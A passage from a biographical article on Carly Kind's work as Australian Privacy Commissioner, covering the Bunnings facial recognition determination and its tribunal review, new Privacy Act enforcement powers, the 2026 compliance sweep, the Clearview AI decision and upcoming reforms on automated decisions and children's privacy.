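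Her own examples suggest that "superseded" is too strong, because the technical work gave campaigners and courts some of the evidence they needed. She credited the Amazon and IBM decisions to years of campaigning by researchers such as Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who also wrote Gender Shades. South Wales Police lost partly because it had not properly considered whether its system might discriminate, which is hard to judge without measuring error rates.

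It has also persisted. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti, 2025) describes a continuing complaint that AI practitioners adopt off-the-shelf ethics tools uncritically. Kind's starting date is also rather late, since according to Public Seminar (2024), DeepMind's founders had asked for an ethics board when Google began talks to buy their company in 2013.

Her preference for enforceable rules over voluntary principles, also found in the 2018 UN report, is the more durable part of the essay. In the South Wales case, the court relied on existing human rights, data protection and equality law. Kind also wrote that critics had been right to object when, earlier that year, the institute hosted "The Ethics Panel to End All Ethics Panels" without a single person of colour on it.

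She returned to surveillance as an expert on a project about AI and free expression for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). In a video for the project, she explained that state surveillance is closely tied to "surveillance capitalism", the business of profiting from data about people's behaviour, and that both can affect free speech and access to information. Prism was one link between them because it drew on data that companies already held, so limits on what companies collect can also limit what a state can obtain from them.

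### Departure

Brookes reported in *Govt appoints standalone privacy, FOI watchdogs* that Kind was on leave from the institute when the Australian government announced her appointment in November 2023. Francine Bennett, a data scientist from the institute's board, was interim director during the leave, so the reports the institute published then were not Kind's work. Kind left in February 2024. Gaia Marcus, who had worked on data strategy in government and the charity sector, took over in June, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Gaia Marcus appointed as new Director of the Ada Lovelace Institute*.

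## Australian Privacy Commissioner since 2024

The Australian government announced Kind's appointment as Privacy Commissioner on 27 November 2023, and she began a five-year term on 26 February 2024. She is one of three commissioners at the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). The Information Commissioner heads the office, the Freedom of Information Commissioner handles public access to government documents, and the Privacy Commissioner is responsible for the Privacy Act 1988, the federal law on the handling of personal information. The Act covers most federal agencies and, with some exceptions, businesses with an annual turnover above A$3 million.

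Australia's first privacy commissioner was Kevin O'Connor, who took up the post in 1989, although some descriptions give Kind that distinction. From 2015 the OAIC had no commissioner who dealt only with privacy, and Dreyfus presented Kind's appointment as restoring a standalone position that the previous Coalition government had abolished. Angelene Falk, who was both Information Commissioner and Privacy Commissioner, kept the privacy role until Kind arrived, according to the OAIC (2023).

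Shortly after starting, Kind explained her move from advocacy to regulation in her interview with the Communications Law Bulletin, which the OAIC republished. Work at the UN and in policy had given her more reach than legal practice, but the pace of change frustrated her. She hoped that a regulator could work "close to both people and policy". The timing also appealed, because the government was preparing major reforms to the Privacy Act and she had not lived in Australia for more than 15 years.

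When the interviewer asked which developments would occupy her most, Kind said the standard answer was AI, but hers was "slightly more mundane". She said many of the most harmful uses of personal information had been common for years, and regulators still had a lot of work to do on them.

### The Bunnings determination

Her best-known case began before she took office. Between November 2018 and November 2021, the hardware chain Bunnings ran facial recognition in 63 stores in Victoria and New South Wales. The system captured the face of everyone who came in, probably hundreds of thousands of people, and compared each one with a database of people Bunnings had identified as a risk, for example because of past crime or violence. The consumer group CHOICE investigated the practice in 2022, and the OAIC opened its own investigation that year.

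Kind published her determination, the formal finding that ends such an investigation, on 19 November 2024. She decided the case under the Australian Privacy Principles, the core rules of the Privacy Act. One principle bars organisations from collecting sensitive information, which includes biometric information, without consent unless an exception applies. "We can't change our face," Kind said in the OAIC's *Bunnings breached Australians' privacy with facial recognition tool*.

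Bunnings argued that it had not collected most shoppers' information, because the system held unmatched faces for only milliseconds. Kind rejected this. The lawyers Kallenbach, Rychkova and Bellis (2024) explain in *Bunnings under the hammer for facial recognition breach* that how long an organisation holds information does not affect whether it has collected it.

The company also relied on two exceptions, which allow an organisation to collect sensitive information without consent if it reasonably believes this is necessary to prevent a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety, or to act on suspected unlawful activity. To decide whether the collection was necessary, Kind considered whether facial recognition was a suitable and effective response to repeat offenders, whether Bunnings had less intrusive alternatives, and whether the intrusion was proportionate to the benefit. She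 accepted that the technology might reduce violence and theft, but found that scanning everyone who walked in went further than the problem reasonably required.

She also found that Bunnings had failed to tell customers properly about its facial recognition system. The signs were unclear and sometimes missing, according to Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*. The company lacked relevant staff training and a clear policy for managing the information. Kind ordered it to destroy the data and not to repeat the practice. Bunnings had already paused the system during the investigation.

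In *OAIC Determination on Bunnings* (2024), Digital Rights Watch welcomed a "landmark decision" that other companies should take as a warning. Bunnings managing director Mike Schneider (2024) said the company had hoped Kind would accept that it had balanced privacy against the safety of its staff and customers. Bunnings applied to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can reconsider the merits of a decision and replace it with its own.

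### What survived the tribunal's review

The tribunal heard the case in October 2025 and set aside Kind's determination on 4 February 2026. InDaily's *Bunnings hails landmark victory over use of facial tech* (2026) reported the result much as the company saw it. In *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology*, Klimt, Brown and Suzuki (2026) of the law firm Clayton Utz more precisely described the appeal as successful in part.

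The tribunal accepted most of Kind's legal reasoning. It agreed that Bunnings had collected biometric information, even if only for an instant, and that she had asked the right three questions about the exceptions. It also upheld her findings on openness and notice. Bunnings had not properly notified shoppers and should have carried out a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment, according to a statement the OAIC issued that day.

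The tribunal disagreed with her about consent. It accepted that the system "involves a significant intrusion into the privacy of individuals", but found that Bunnings could use it without consent for the limited purpose of fighting serious retail crime and protecting people in its stores. Its reasons depended largely on Bunnings' circumstances, so a bookshop, for example, would find it much harder to rely on them. Repeat offenders were responsible for serious violence and theft, the stores were unusually large, and many of the goods, such as axes and drills, could serve as weapons. The tribunal also gave Bunnings credit for keeping the data secure and retaining little of it.

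Kind lost on the main question for shoppers, which is whether a store can scan their faces without asking. In its statement, the OAIC fairly described the ruling as an "important reiteration" of the principles of Australian privacy law, but it played down this loss.

Kind did not appeal. An appeal to the Federal Court would have had to raise a question of law, and her remaining disagreement with the tribunal was mostly about how to weigh the facts. In the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, she told retailers to treat the ruling as "a useful case study, rather than a green light". The Monash article, by contrast, warned of a possible surveillance free-for-all. The law firm Mallesons, in *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner*, agreed with Kind because the decision depended so heavily on its facts.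 Still, other retailers can now build their own cases around an example of mass scanning that a tribunal approved.

The OAIC updated its guidance for retailers in mid-2026 to reflect the ruling. *Privacy commissioner updates guidance on facial recognition technology in retail spaces* (Dino, 2026) reports that, according to the guidance, the Privacy Act neither bans the technology nor expressly permits it. A retailer should assess the privacy risks before it starts, and should look at each store separately if conditions differ. The retailer also has to consider whether ordinary cameras, guards, staff training or closer work with the police would be enough. A prominent sign doesn't normally amount to consent, and a sign that mentions only CCTV doesn't even give proper notice.

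Kind said in the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces* that the law requires a "precautionary approach". She cited the regulator's survey, in which 45% of Australians named facial recognition among the biggest privacy risks they faced, up from 27% in 2023. The survey supports her view that people are worried, but it can't establish what the Act requires. She had relied on public opinion similarly at the Ada Lovelace Institute.

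In August 2025 Kind found that the discount chain Kmart had also broken the Privacy Act by using facial recognition to detect refund fraud. The tribunal is due to hear Kmart's challenge in early 2027, which will test how far the Bunnings ruling goes. Refund fraud is a weaker justification than violence against staff, so Kmart could lose even if the tribunal follows its Bunnings reasoning.

### New enforcement powers

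The Bunnings determination carried no fine because a determination can't impose one. Until December 2024, the OAIC could seek a penalty only by taking an organisation to court over a serious or repeated interference with privacy. This process was slow, and the Federal Court didn't order the first civil penalty under the Privacy Act until October 2025, when it ordered Australian Clinical Labs to pay A$5.8 million over a 2022 data breach.

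Amendments to the Act in December 2024 gave the OAIC quicker ways to act on breaches, including infringement notices, which let an organisation pay a set penalty instead of going to court, and compliance notices, which order an organisation to fix a problem. Clifford Chance's *Spotlight on data protection regulatory risks in Australia* (2026) puts the maximum penalty under an infringement notice at A$66,000 for a listed corporation and A$19,800 for other entities. If the OAIC goes to court over the same kind of breach, a corporation can face a penalty of up to A$330,000. The office also gained powers of entry, search and seizure, and can hold public inquiries if the minister approves or directs them.

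Parliament's privacy amendments left out much of what privacy advocates wanted. Mondaq's *A turning point in privacy enforcement* notes that they omitted many of the more substantive proposals on individual rights. Kind had joined the OAIC expecting major reform, but the first round mostly gave her better ways to enforce the existing rules.

### The 2026 privacy sweep

In January 2026 the OAIC began its first compliance sweep, a review of the privacy policies of about 60 businesses. It chose six sectors that collect personal information face to face: property rental and sales, pharmacies, licensed venues, car rental, car dealerships, and pawnbrokers and second-hand dealers. A person who wants to view a flat or enter a bar often has to hand over details on the spot, with little chance to read the terms. Kind had said in 2024 that ordinary practices like these needed more attention.

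The reviewers checked each policy against the contents the Act requires, such as what information a business collects, how and why. Kind called a clear policy "the first building block of better privacy practices" in Australasian Lawyer's *OAIC initiates inaugural compliance sweep to start 2026*, and hoped the sweep would make businesses think about their practices more widely.

The sweep found policies that were vague, ambiguous or full of legal language. Crotty (2026) quotes the regulator in *Agencies on notice as privacy watchdog cracks down on personal data handling* on an estate agent whose policy mentioned collecting information through "conversations" with its representatives. The policy did not disclose that the agent collected personal information at open houses, or why. O'Donoghue (2026) reports in *Privacy policy not just for online data* that pharmacies' policies also had room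 for improvement.

On 3 December 2026 the OAIC (2026) announced that it had issued infringement and compliance notices for the first time. Crotty reports that the notices went to businesses the OAIC had found in breach of privacy law. The day before the announcement, the consultant Mark Neely had warned in *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure* (Neely, 2026) that a business could face a penalty for a deficient policy even if nobody had complained or suffered harm.

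Kind had previously said that a significant proportion of the businesses reviewed did not comply. Her statement doesn't show how common non-compliance is across the six sectors, because the OAIC paid particular attention to high-profile and high-risk businesses, including some with earlier data breaches. A sweep of policies also can't establish whether a business collects too much data, even if its policy describes the collection accurately. That requires an investigation like the one Bunnings faced.

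In an interim report in August 2025, the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, proposed making privacy law less prescriptive by letting organisations meet their obligations through a "best interests" test. It also advised against a right to have personal information erased. The OAIC made a submission in response. A general test might spare businesses some paperwork, but it would be harder to enforce quickly. The sweep worked because reviewers could check a policy against a specific list.

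### Clearview AI and limited resources

Kind's most contentious use of her discretion was her decision not to continue the case against Clearview AI, a US company that built a facial recognition service for police by copying billions of photographs from the internet. In 2021 Falk found that Clearview had breached Australians' privacy and ordered it to stop collecting their images and delete those it had. Clearview challenged the order but withdrew its challenge in 2023.

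In August 2024 Kind announced that the OAIC would not take further action against the company. She pointed out that regulators in at least three countries had investigated it and that it faced a class action in the United States. Falk's order still applied, but it meant little if nobody checked that the company had obeyed it. Dropping the matter was also awkward because Kind was about to rule against a hardware chain that had deleted most people's facial data within milliseconds.

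Kind has defended choices like this by pointing to her office's limited staff. There is good evidence that its workload has grown faster than its budget. According to an OAIC briefing, changes to money-laundering law from July 2026 would bring roughly 120,000 more entities under the Privacy Act, and the office received no additional funding to regulate them. An Australian retailer is also a more practical target than a foreign company that may ignore an order, and a ruling on one retailer can guide many others. But a regulator that follows this reasoning too consistently will be most lenient with companies that are hard to enforce orders against.

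### AI and personal data

When she dropped the Clearview case, Kind said Clearview's practices were troubling and becoming more common because companies were collecting data to develop generative AI. Her office published two guides on AI in October 2024. One tells developers that they can't assume they may train a model on personal information just because it is publicly available online. The other advises organisations that use commercial AI products not to enter personal information into public chatbots. Like the OAIC's facial recognition guidance, the guides explain how the office thinks the existing principles apply and did not create new law.

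Kind is also concerned that the companies with the most personal data will control foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie many AI products. She had a similar worry about concentrated power in her earlier work on surveillance. Privacy law can help, but it can also make the problem worse. If a regulator stops small developers from copying personal data off the web while large platforms train models on their own users' data, the platforms gain an advantage. To avoid this, a regulator has to be just as strict about companies reusing data they already hold.

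### Automated decisions and children's privacy

Two further parts of the 2024 reforms take effect on 10 December 2026. The first concerns automated decision-making, in which a computer program makes a decision about a person or does a substantial part of making it. From that date, organisations under the Privacy Act that use programs this way for decisions that could significantly affect people's rights or interests must disclose it in their privacy policies, along with the kinds of personal information used and the kinds of decisions involved. The duty covers simple scoring software as well as AI, and can apply even if an employee approves the result.

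The new duty only partly meets the 2018 UN report's concern about automated decisions that people can't challenge. A tenant could learn from an agency's policy that it uses software to rank applications, but not why the software ranked that tenant last. The duty also doesn't give the tenant a right to have a person review the application. And anyone who wants the information has to find and read the policy, the kind of document that the sweep often found unclear.

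The second is the Children's Online Privacy Code, which the OAIC has to develop. It will set out how social media and other online services that children are likely to access must apply the privacy principles. In January 2026 the law firm McCullough Robertson, in *Data Privacy Week* (2026), still described the code as a draft due to take effect by 10 December.

The code's scope avoids part of the problem with age checks that Kind's 2017 paper for UNICEF left unresolved. A service can judge whether children are likely to use it without checking each user's age, and if it gives everyone the stronger protections, it never has to check. But a service that wants to keep profiling adults for advertising while protecting children still has to tell them apart, and may collect more information about both.

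A second round of reform is still to come. The Association of Corporate Counsel expects it to have a bigger impact than the first. The government has agreed in principle to remove the exemption for small businesses, which would give Kind's office many more organisations to regulate.
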